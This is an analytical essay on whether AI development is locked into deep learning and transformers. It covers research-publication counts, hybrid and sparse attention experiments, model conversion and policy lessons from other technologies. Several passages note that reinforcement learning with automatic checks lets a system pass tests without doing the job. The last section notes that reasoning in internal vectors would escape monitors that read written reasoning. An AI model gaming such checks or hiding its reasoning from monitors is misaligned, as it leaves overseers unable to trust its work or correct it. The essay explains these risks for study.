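Developers of the leading paradigm have learned something about how their systems fail. They test whether a model will help with dangerous tasks, examine its internal calculations, train it to refuse harmful requests and monitor the reasoning it writes down. This knowledge grows with use, partly because more users find more faults and partly because companies hire people to work on them. EconoTimes reports that the amount of work OpenAI's staff directed to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026.

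Much of this work concerns current systems. OpenAI said in September that its safety effort starts with the problems it sees today in coding agents. Some of the resulting methods would carry over to another paradigm. For example, a test of whether a system will help with a cyberattack works on any system that accepts instructions. But a monitor that reads written reasoning doesn't work on a system that doesn't reason in words, and a method for interpreting attention layers doesn't work on a system without them.

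The second example in Arthur's terms is about danger instead of usefulness. Suppose that each adoption of a paradigm funds one unit of research into its safety, and that every 50 units halve its danger. Paradigm A starts with a danger of 20 and B with 12, so B is safer whenever both have received the same amount of research. After 150 adoptions of A and none of B, however, A's danger has fallen to 2.5, while B's is still 12. A careful developer would choose A, and would be right to at that point. B would need about 113 units of research to match A's current safety.

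If two-thirds of the research on A also applied to B, B's danger would already be down to 3, and 13 more units would be enough. The case for funding safety methods that work on several paradigms therefore doesn't depend on knowing which paradigm is best. All the figures here are invented, and nobody has measured how much safety knowledge carries over.

Unlike the other sources of increasing returns, this one can make lock-in beneficial. Lyman was cautious about unfamiliar reactors for a similar reason: a design's faults become known through long use. Regulation could strengthen the effect. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules. If such rules required tests that make sense only for language models, developers of other systems would face the same regulatory barrier as builders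 of gas-cooled reactors.

### What weakens the leader's advantage

In Arthur's model, two designs can share the market if the returns to adoption level off. In 2020, Hooker saw signs that returns were leveling off in AI. One image network had grown from 21.8 million to 41.1 million parameters between versions, but its accuracy had risen only from 78.8% to 80%. A shortage of new training data could also make returns level off.

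So far, developers have found new ways to improve the leading paradigm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capabilities. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index does not yet show a slowdown, although The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end. The index also does not measure progress per dollar, so costs may still be rising faster than benefits.

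General-purpose hardware also makes it easier to change course. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Because those other models were also OpenAI's, this shows that GPUs can move between projects within a company, but not that they would suit a different paradigm equally well.

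Deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch help some rivals as much as they help the leading design. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe modern deep-learning frameworks as tools for backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors. State-space models, diffusion models and many world models also use backpropagation, so PyTorch supports them well. It is much less useful for methods that learn in other ways.

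Open publication strengthens the leading paradigm by letting new companies copy it, but it also lets rivals borrow the leader's improvements, as researchers did when they updated ResNets. Transformer developers can also adopt a rival's best ideas, in which case the paradigm changes gradually and nobody pays the full cost of switching.

Engineers can also deliberately create new combinations of hardware and algorithms. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes designing the two together, starting from the physical behaviour of the circuits. This might make a neglected method practical, but someone must pay for a chip before the method has users. Hooker estimated that hardware based on new materials would take 10 to 20 years, and thought public funding was far too small to support many such attempts.

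### Which effects have the best evidence

The table ranks the sources of increasing returns by the strength of the evidence for them, strongest first, not by the size of their effects, which nobody has measured on a common scale.

| Source of increasing returns | What it mainly favours | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Chip makers, and transformers in the case of attention kernels | Direct measurements by Mince and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues |
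| Chips | Networks that rely on matrix multiplication | The same task on CPUs and GPUs; tests of capsule networks |
| Benchmarks and peer review | The leading paradigm | Repeated comparisons in metric learning and image recognition |
| AI-assisted research | Companies with the best agents, and possibly their paradigm | OpenAI's internal records, with no comparison between paradigms |
| Capital | The leading paradigm and large companies | Rising training costs, but only inference about investors' motives |
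| Skills | Deep learning as a whole | Historical accounts |
| Data and revenue | Individual companies | A plausible mechanism |
| Safety knowledge | The leading paradigm | A plausible mechanism and a parallel with nuclear regulation |

The largest gaps that Mince and colleagues found were between chip makers, and the advantage of GPUs extends to most of the transformer's current rivals. AI-assisted research and safety knowledge could do more than these better-measured effects to entrench one paradigm, because both may keep growing with use, but there is much less evidence about them. Developers could gather more fairly cheaply by giving the same agents matched research tasks on a transformer and on a rival, and by checking which existing safety tests still work on the rival.

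## Publication records and engineering tests of lock-in in AI

If deep learning grows more attractive as more people use it, AI research should concentrate on it, and developers should find it hard to switch even to a better design. Researchers have tested the first prediction by counting papers. The second requires engineering tests, in which developers build similar systems in different ways and compare them.

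### The variety of AI research up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for the pattern that David, Arthur and Cowan had described in older technologies. They took 1.84 million scientific papers that researchers had posted online by August 2020 and selected those about AI. A topic model, which is a program that groups words that often appear in the same abstracts, then sorted the papers into several hundred topics. They measured the variety of these topics in three ways:

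- Balance is how evenly the papers spread across the topics.
- Weitzman's measure adds up the differences between topics, however few papers each topic has.
- The Rao-Stirling index combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, and then adds up the results.

Suppose half of all papers are about image recognition and half are about logic, and the distance between these topics is 0.9. The pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 to the Rao-Stirling index. If logic shrinks to a tenth of the papers, the contribution falls to 0.081. Weitzman's measure stays the same as long as there are still some papers about logic.

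The balance and Rao-Stirling measures of variety rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Some checks with other methods showed a decline, but on most measures variety stopped growing. The topics mostly reflect a paper's subject, so the field would still look varied if researchers used transformers for images, speech and medicine alike. Topics linked to symbolic AI and to statistical methods outside deep learning did lose ground.

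Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on GPUs, advertising and deep learning, while universities did more work on health, ethics and less fashionable techniques. The evidence was weaker in a comparison of 188 individual organisations, where all 12 estimates based on balance and the Rao-Stirling index suggested that companies were narrower, but only three were clearly different from zero. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, so the profit motive cannot be the whole explanation.

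Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, estimated how often researchers published on each machine-learning method, rather than each topic, from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on its rivals, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed flat. Because the field was growing fast, the rivals' share of it shrank.

Koch and Peterson attribute this "monoculture" partly to benchmarks, which US government funders promoted from the late 1980s because they wanted measurable progress. Papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could stand out by learning from little data. Tables that ranked methods by accuracy alone largely replaced these plots, which favored networks that improve with more data and computing. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding more of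 both was "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas a breakthrough was unpredictable.

But benchmarks had also helped deep learning overcome an earlier consensus against it. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet. AlexNet, the network that changed people's minds in 2012, beat every rival on ImageNet by more than ten percentage points, so the concentration that followed began with a real difference in performance.

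### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Large language models now account for much of AI research, but the share depends on what one counts. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 3,720 of 19,800 papers in 2025. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a much broader list of 90 terms and then had a language model check the abstracts. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) recorded which models researchers had used as tools or studied in 74,029 papers on language technology.

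| Source | Papers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five leading AI conferences, 2025 | "Language model" in a keyword | 19% |
| Kostikova and colleagues | Online papers in four AI categories, early 2025 | About large language models | About 30% |
| Kostikova and colleagues | Mainly language-technology venues, up to 2024 | About large language models | Almost 80% |
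| Dong, Locatelli and colleagues | Language-technology papers, 2023 to mid-2026 | Uses a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | 48% |
| Dong, Locatelli and colleagues | The same papers | Uses a large language model that anyone can download | 54% |

The last two groups overlap, and even together they understate the use of transformers, because Dong, Locatelli and colleagues separately count BERT and similar older models, which are also transformers.

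Researchers are also changing where they publish. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), active language researchers published about 80% of their papers at language conferences until 2020 but 63% in 2025, as they sent more of their work to general machine-learning conferences. Trends at a single group of conferences may therefore not reflect the field as a whole.

None of these figures show whether researchers crowd into language models because they are the best approach available or because of lock-in, with funding, tools and reviewers keeping researchers from trying a better one. The counts show that a newer method can still attract researchers quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 128 papers on diffusion models in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. They also looked for early signs of such surges, and by those signs, world models may surge between 2026 and 2028.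 In a test on past data, only 27% of the topics they flagged went on to surge, though that was twice the rate for topics in general.

### Two fast changes of method

Developers have made two major changes to their methods since 2017, each within a few years. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it soon overtook recurrent networks in machine translation. BERT followed in 2018. By 2021 transformers were so widespread that an industry report cited by Fishman and Hancox-Li described them as taking machine learning "by storm". Recurrent networks had been the standard for text, but developers soon replaced them despite having years of experience with them.

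However, this change left most of the paradigm in place. Transformers ran on the same GPUs, used the same frameworks and still learned by backpropagation. Koch and Peterson found essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021, after developers discovered they could keep improving results by making transformers larger.

The other change was the use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, which began in 2024 and spread during 2025. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company MiniMax, describes pre-training as only the base, with most of the model's practical ability coming from later training on tasks such as fixing real software. Reinforcement learning was already a large and steadily growing research topic, so developers were adding a familiar method to the transformer. Each such addition is one more method that a rival architecture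 must work with.

### Rivals to full attention

In full attention, a model compares each new token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one. Linear attention replaces this record with a summary S of fixed size. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the rule for one version, Lightning Attention:

S(t) = γ·S(t−1) + v(t)·k(t)ᵀ

At token t, the model shrinks the old summary by a factor γ below 1 and adds the new information v(t)·k(t)ᵀ. If γ is 0.99, information from 100 tokens ago keeps 37% of its weight, and information from 500 tokens ago keeps less than 1%. Maintaining the summary takes little compute, but exact names and numbers are harder to recall from it. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal*, this weakness has limited the commercial use of linear attention, although newer versions have better methods for selecting what to keep.

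Mamba-2, a state-space model, uses a similar rule but lets γ change with the text. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) took the design of Llama 2, an openly available transformer, and replaced only its attention. Mamba-2 came much closer to the accuracy of full attention than plain linear attention did. The paper's scaling test used a model of about 700 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

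The strongest evidence for a rival to the transformer comes from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared two models of about 7 billion parameters, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 is a transformer in which three-quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention, so each token sees only the recent text in those layers. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. Every fourth layer in both models uses ordinary attention.

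The hybrid reached the same prediction error as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. It also trained slightly faster per token in early tests, so existing GPUs and software did not put it at a disadvantage. After pre-training it was better at mathematics but slightly worse at writing code, and after a further stage of training it led in every main category. On a test of finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method for handling long texts.

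The comparison is not perfectly controlled. For example, the further stage used somewhat different data and settings for the hybrid, so the pre-training results give the fairest comparison. Those results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers dominate simply because they are best. Companies including Nvidia and Alibaba have also trained hybrids, but Merrill and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on whether the gains justify the cost and risk of switching.

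None of these comparisons includes text diffusion models, which would need a separate test because they change the training objective as well as the architecture.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax switched to a hybrid attention design and then returned to full attention. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined Lightning Attention with full attention, but M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer. Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains the decision on behalf of the team that pre-trained M2.

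The first problem was quality. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. They still could not tell whether the tests would predict performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computing, although the purpose of efficient attention was to reduce computing.

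Immature tools were a further reason. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention once a text exceeds a few thousand tokens, but Sun listed several obstacles to achieving this in practice:

- Many linear designs leave much of a GPU idle while it waits for data from memory.
- Linear attention loses accuracy more easily when developers store numbers with fewer digits to save memory.
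- It lacked good support for prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when many requests begin with the same text.
- Nobody had settled how to combine it with speculative decoding, in which a fast component drafts several tokens and the full model checks them.

Sun thought the problems with precision, caching and decoding all "seem solvable", and Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, similarly attributes them to implementation rather than to inherent limits of every efficient method. Training an earlier model with reinforcement learning had also exposed serious problems with numerical precision. Linear attention therefore had to fit a training method that had become standard while full attention was dominant.

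MiniMax also tried combining full attention with sliding windows for M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the scores:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Fixing software (SWE-verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
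| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

Performance suffered mostly on long texts and some agent tasks, which matter a great deal for the products MiniMax wanted to sell. But the test favoured the established design, because the team tried to adapt a model already pre-trained on full attention. Sun explains that many of the patterns a model uses to look back over a text form early in pre-training and that later training can hardly change them, so the model's own development was path dependent. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a different hybrid with sliding windows that matched or beat full attention. Its developers credit a learned setting that lets a token ignore the rest of the text when none of it is relevant. Sun had ruled out that kind of explanation for MiniMax's failure, so the two teams' results remain hard to reconcile.

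Within days, many people online had concluded that efficient attention was dead. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) objected that MiniMax had not said so. tscholak had a stake in the matter as a member of a team building hybrids, but later events supported the objection. In June 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) described the mechanism of the company's next model, M3. A small added component scores blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16 of them for each new token, always including the most recent block. Ordinary attention then runs on only those 2,048 tokens, which make up 0.2% of a million-token text.

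In a test model with 109 billion parameters, sparse attention scored higher than full attention on 24 of 30 benchmarks. With a context of a million tokens, it reduced the computation for attention by a factor of 28, processed input 14 times faster and generated output 7.6 times faster.

MiniMax therefore returned to full attention partly because the hybrid had a real weakness, not only because of the available tools. Tools still influenced the next alternative, as Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention partly to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. The company replaced full attention with this closely related design after about eight months.

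### Converting a trained model

Developers can avoid some of the cost of switching by converting a model they have already trained. They replace its attention layers and train the new ones to imitate the old, a method called distillation, while the rest of the model keeps what it has learned. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025), researchers first trained the new layers to reproduce the old attention's behaviour, using about 25 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the model with one to five more passes of the same size. The conversion used at most 150 million tokens, whereas MiniMax pre-trained M2 on 29 trillion. However, the training samples were only 1,024 tokens long, so the conversion gives little assurance about long texts.

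Lai and colleagues tested conversion at much larger scale. They took a model that had trained on 2.6 trillion tokens with full attention, switched it to sparse attention and trained it on another 400 billion. They compared it with two models that had used a single type of attention throughout, on the same total of 3 trillion tokens:

| Benchmark | Full attention throughout | Converted to sparse | Sparse throughout |
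|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| Finding information in 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 77.2 | 84.2 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 66.0 | 67.7 | 65.5 |

The converted model beat full attention on 14 of the 30 benchmarks, lost on 15 and tied on one. Conversion used 13% of the training budget and caused little overall loss, but it gave up most of the possible gain from using sparse attention from the start. These benchmarks may miss weaknesses that appear only later, as happened with MiniMax's first hybrid.

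Conversion seems to work best between similar designs. MiniMax tried to adapt a trained model to sliding windows but failed even after training it on hundreds of billions to trillions of extra tokens, probably because a fixed window cuts off distant text that the model has learned to use. Sparse attention keeps the relevant distant passages available. A design without attention layers, or one that learns from something other than text, could reuse less of an existing model.

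### Moving software between chips

AI agents are making it easier to leave Nvidia's CUDA software. Zuhair reports in *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend* that Anthropic's coding agent moved a body of CUDA code to ROCm, the equivalent system for AMD's chips, in half an hour. Zuhair cautions that this may work only for simpler kernels. Conventional tools could already automate some of the conversion. In one of its own tests, AMD found that such a tool could keep up to 81% of a program's CUDA code, which left engineers to deal with the rest.

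In 2026 AMD introduced software that gives its engineers' knowledge of ROCm to coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. It also released a system of agents for speeding up finished models on its chips. 0dev's *Claude Autonomously Ports AI Workloads to AMD MI355X GPUs, Bypassing CUDA Moat* reports that Claude used these tools to move Anthropic's own workloads to new AMD chips in a weekend, with no human writing code. The account is second-hand, and AMD and Anthropic both benefit from it.

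If agents can port code reliably, Nvidia's software advantage will shrink, but the transformer's advantage may not. Writing fast code for a new architecture is harder than porting because there is no existing program to use as a reference.

### Which layers are locked in

The evidence looks contradictory only if one treats AI as a single design. Its layers change at very different speeds:

| Layer | Recent record |
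|---|---|
| Model version | A third of the language-technology papers that used closed models relied on at least one version that its maker had shut down by June 2026 |
| Type of attention | MiniMax went from a hybrid to full attention to sparse attention in less than two years |
| Architecture | Transformers displaced recurrent networks within a few years of 2017, and hybrids are now spreading |
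| Training method | Developers have kept pre-training and added reinforcement learning for reasoning since 2024 |
| Large neural networks that learn from huge datasets by gradient descent | No replacement since about 2012 |

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning, because AlexNet appeared in December 2012. The basic method, gradient descent, is older. It adjusts a network's connections in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Koch and Peterson quote Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared modern networks with one from 1989 and concluded that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level".

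Lock-in does not describe the choice of attention type well, since MiniMax changed it twice and developers can convert trained models from one type to another. For the transformer as a whole, the evidence is mixed. Hybrid models can match or beat it, but the most successful ones keep some attention layers and run on the same chips and frameworks. Lock-in is most plausible for deep learning as a whole, where funding, skills, hardware and benchmarks all favour the same approach, but even there the evidence is indirect. Deep learning may have lasted because nothing better exists, and the engineering tests cannot settle the question because they compare only large neural networks trained by gradient descent.

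Safety probably depends more on the lower layers than on the type of attention. Koch and Peterson point out that decision trees and Bayesian networks, which were popular before deep learning, were much easier to explain than a network with billions of connections, which is largely opaque. Replacing full attention with sparse attention leaves that problem almost unchanged. Architecture can still matter, for example if a new design reasons without writing its steps in words that people can monitor.

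The training method also affects safety directly, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour the developers did not intend. The method has changed substantially since 2024, unlike the reliance on large neural networks. Developers changed it to improve performance on reasoning and agent tasks, which they could measure much more easily than safety.

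## When the choice of AI paradigm can still be influenced

By the time developers know how dangerous an AI paradigm is, they may have built too much on it to switch to another. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote this passage and complain that many writers cite the dilemma but ignore the remedies Collingridge proposed.

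Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later at a low "control cost", the cost of remedying a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. When nobody can estimate that cost, options with low fixed costs are safer, because less money is lost if they fail. He also listed warning signs of an inflexible technology, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which apply to nuclear power. AI has shorter lead times, since pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months, but it also needs a great deal of capital and specialised chips.

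A technology can also become harder to change because people plan for more of it. Collingridge's example is the "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expected demand to grow and built power stations just in case. Consumers then used the extra electricity, which seemed to prove the forecast right. Something similar could happen in AI if companies build data centres for models that need enormous amounts of computing, and the spare capacity then makes such models the natural choice.

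According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people a real say. Other critics find the distinction between "early" and "late" too simple. That objection applies to AI, where developers change some layers of the design every few years and hardly change others. They may still be able to choose a different attention mechanism long after it is too late to choose an alternative to deep learning.

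### Narrow windows, blind giants and angry orphans

Paul David described a similar problem in economic terms in 1987. He used "narrow windows" for the short periods in which a government can change the outcome at modest cost. He called governments "blind giants" because they have the most power over a new technology when they know the least about it. His "angry orphans" are the users of a losing design, who are stranded when its makers stop improving it. A government that helps one design win therefore gives users of the losing designs good reason to resent the decision.

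Puffert notes in *Path dependence* that David was especially interested in cases where lock-in happens before anyone knows what the different paths would yield. The people who make the early choices usually have sensible reasons for them. David's example is the IBM engineers who hurried to produce a personal computer and did not consider how much memory later users would need to run several large programs at once. The engineers had no reason to think about the industry that would grow up around their machine.

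David recommended that governments try to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and fund better information in the meantime. This is nearly the opposite of picking winners, which his critics assumed anyone worried about lock-in would want governments to do. The delay hurts people who could have used the leading design, because they have to wait or put up with incompatible ones. How long to wait depends on how fast knowledge is improving. If another year of research would reveal little about which AI paradigm is safer, there is not much point in delaying.

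### How long earlier choices stayed open

The earlier cases differ both in how long a modest effort could have changed the outcome and in who could have made that effort.

| Technology | When the choice was most open | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | 1946 to 1953, and less easily until about 1963 | A few naval officers and commissioners, then governments that subsidised plants |
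| The C language | Late 1970s to mid-1980s | Computer makers, universities and many separate programmers |
| Solar power | From the 1970s, with no clear end | Governments, through research funding and guaranteed prices |

The choice of reactor design and the adoption of C each stayed open to influence for less than ten years. In 1953, a handful of people could have kept the reactor choice open, and their own staff had told them how. No one had comparable control over the adoption of C. An expert who wanted safer languages in 1980 would have had to persuade a whole profession, one employer or university at a time.

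Solar power had a much longer window because customers could switch to it late without converting anything. Governments also knew what harm they wanted to reduce before they spent most of the money, whereas the danger of C became widely known only after most programmers had committed to it.

AI resembles the reactor case in that a few companies train the leading models, so a small number of people could still redirect much of the work. But those companies compete, and Collingridge thought competition could narrow a field, because rivals try to get ahead on the same path instead of looking for another. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission could have waited a few months in 1953 without losing customers to a competitor.

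### When a government should support the laggard

In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer used a version of Arthur's model to work out when a government should intervene. In the model, one of two standards suits more than half of all adopters, but the government doesn't know which and can judge only from what people have chosen so far. It can intervene once, by subsidising a number of adoptions or making them itself.

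A government that cares only about current users should support the leader immediately, because more people gain when the larger network grows. A government that cares only about future users should wait until just before lock-in, since every adoption gives it more information, and then support the laggard with enough adoptions to halve the leader's lead.

Suppose that 55% of adopters prefer the better standard, and that the market locks in when either standard leads by more than 20 adopters. By the usual formula for random walks, the worse standard wins about 1.5% of the time if nobody intervenes. If the government waits for a lead of 20 and cuts it to 10, the risk falls to about 0.4%. Cutting the lead to zero would bring the risk back to 1.5%, because the contest would start again without the information from earlier choices. In a closer contest, where 51% prefer the better standard, the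 best intervention only reduces the risk from about 30% to 26%.

In practice, no government knows exactly when the point of no return will come, so waiting until the last moment is dangerous. The model also assumes that people's choices show which standard is better. That is reasonable for telephones but not for a design that endangers people who don't use it, because its popularity doesn't show how dangerous it is. For AI, waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to test the safety of the competing designs.

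Cabral and Kretschmer conclude that a government with moderate patience may do best to support neither side. Their example is the second generation of mobile phones. European authorities imposed a common standard early, while the United States let several compete. Europeans adopted mobile phones faster at first and could use them in more places, but these advantages later faded. The American approach did more to prepare for the next generation, since the competing third-generation standards were both based on CDMA, the technology that had survived the competition in the United States.

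Government purchases can also fail to save a design that is falling behind. In the 1970s the US Air Force chose a military version of the DC-10 airliner over a Boeing design and ordered about 60 aircraft. According to Cabral and Kretschmer, the order kept the DC-10 programme alive only "for a while longer".

### Whether anyone can steer AI

One reason to try to influence the choice of AI paradigm is that keeping an alternative available costs relatively little. By the figures given earlier, the three test runs needed to plot a rival's scaling curve might cost less than $5 million, about 1% of the cost of training a leading model. If early choices in AI persist as they did in computing, it is worth spending that much to find out whether a rival deserves more funding.

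A new paradigm would also reopen the choice, and many researchers have thought one would be necessary. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). The survey is now fairly old, and reinforcement learning for reasoning spread widely in the following months. Even if the respondents were right about scaling, developers may reach artificial general intelligence by adding methods to the present paradigm instead of replacing it.

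Jedlička objects to forecasts that treat the course of AI as if technology alone determined it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Beliefs about a technology can also be self-fulfilling, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can ruin a sound bank. If investors and students all believe that no rival to deep learning can compete, nobody will fund one or learn to build it.

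Some AI safety researchers nevertheless doubt that anyone could make a very different, safer paradigm competitive. Each developer gains a lot from using the strongest available method, so a safer but weaker one would lose customers. On this view, people overestimate their influence over technology because they would like to have it. These researchers think it would be more useful to reduce the harms of the present paradigm, add safeguards or regulate it. When a less harmful technology does replace another, the reason may be commercial. Plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones mainly because they were much cheaper, even if some of their inventors also wanted to save elephants.

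The best-known counterexample is renewable energy, but people disagree about how much it has achieved. Sceptics point out that solar panels supply only about 2% of the world's energy, while defenders cite the much larger renewable share of European electricity. Both figures can be right because they use different totals. Sceptics also ask whether solar power would have become cheap without policy, but the study by Kavlak and colleagues attributes most of the fall in panel costs to policies that expanded the market.

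Solar power shows that governments can deliberately make a cleaner technology competitive, but most of its sales came after it became cheap, so it isn't evidence that buyers will accept a permanently worse product. The sceptics' preferred remedies for climate change have not done better. Nuclear fission was available for decades without displacing fossil fuels, and nobody has tried large-scale geo-engineering to cool the planet.

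For AI, the crucial question is whether a safer paradigm would catch up with enough investment, like the slow starter in Arthur's example. If so, temporary support could be enough. If it would always be weaker, developers would have to accept a lasting disadvantage, and only regulation covering all the main competitors could keep them from switching back.

### Two early guesses about lock-in

Before large language models dominated the field, AI safety researchers tried to identify choices in AI research that might become locked in, such as the programming language. Nearly all machine-learning researchers used Python, which leaves many errors undiscovered until a program runs. Had history gone slightly differently, they might have used OCaml, whose strict checks catch some of those errors in advance. Python is still the standard language, as predicted. But few people think such errors are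 a major source of danger from AI, and if they turn out to be, coding agents have made it easier to translate programs into another language.

The other candidate was the hand-written reward in reinforcement learning. Researchers usually wrote a formula for the system to maximise and adjusted it until the system behaved acceptably. Such a formula can easily leave out something people care about, and the worry was that textbooks and software would make this approach a habit. Safer alternatives included training systems to imitate people and learning the reward from human judgements.

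This lock-in did not happen. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and developers later made rewards learned from human preferences a standard part of training. But since 2024 they have also relied heavily on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. These checks are similar to the old hand-written rewards and share their weakness, which is that a system may pass the test without doing the job. Developers returned to this kind of reward because it works well for mathematics and programming, not because they were locked into it.

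Both guesses were reasonable at the time. One was about a choice that lasted but did little harm, and the other was about a choice that mattered but changed twice. A government that had acted on them would have been what David calls a "blind giant", with the power to influence a technology before it knew enough to choose well.

### Whether the present paradigm is the worse one

Most worries about lock-in assume that a better alternative to the current paradigm is being lost. The main complaint about deep learning is that its networks are opaque, whereas people could inspect the rules of older symbolic systems. Deep learning also succeeded largely by using more computation, which may have brought powerful AI before researchers could learn to control it.

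But the present paradigm may also be lucky. Language models learned to talk, and absorbed much about human values, long before they were capable enough to be a serious threat. Developers can question them during training and ask them to help find faults. A system that learned to pursue goals in a simulated world before it knew anything about people would offer neither advantage. Developers also show a language model many examples of good behaviour and rely on it to generalise, which may be easier than defining good behaviour in a formula.

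The need for computing power also has some benefits. Leading models require huge numbers of chips, so only a few organisations can build them, and governments can see who they are. If progress depended mainly on a clever algorithm, a small group could make a sudden advance with little warning.

Replacing the paradigm would lose some of these advantages, but perhaps not all of the related research. Behavioural tests might carry over, and so might methods that break a network's calculations into simpler parts, especially if different systems learn similar concepts from the same world. Well-aligned language models could also help monitor a successor. These arguments are plausible but unproven, and they depend on the successor failing in roughly the same ways as current systems.

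The case against deep learning may also change as researchers learn more. Opinions have changed before. The early discussion of lock-in treated hand-written rewards as a danger of the leading approach, but supporters of language models now count the models' grasp of human values as a strength.

Opacity could prove temporary as well. If researchers found a reliable way to explain how a network reaches its decisions, the main complaint against deep learning would be much weaker. A government that had already pushed developers towards another paradigm would then have incurred switching costs to escape a problem that research could solve. This is a good reason to fund research on several paradigms before trying to replace one.

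### Readable or internal reasoning

Developers can still choose how AI models reason, and the choice has clear consequences for safety. The leading models reason in text, which people and monitoring programs can read. A model could instead reason in vectors, the long lists of numbers it uses internally, and write down only the answer.

Vectors can carry much more information than tokens. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. The practical gain is smaller, because a model doesn't use all that capacity, and a model that writes tokens can already use its earlier calculations through attention. But in an ordinary transformer, only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first.

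In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues tested this idea in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, feeds the vector from the model's last layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written solutions, gradually replacing the written steps with vectors.

| Task | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with vectors | Average length with text | Average length with vectors |
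|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Logic puzzles that require planning | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49 tokens | 14 tokens |

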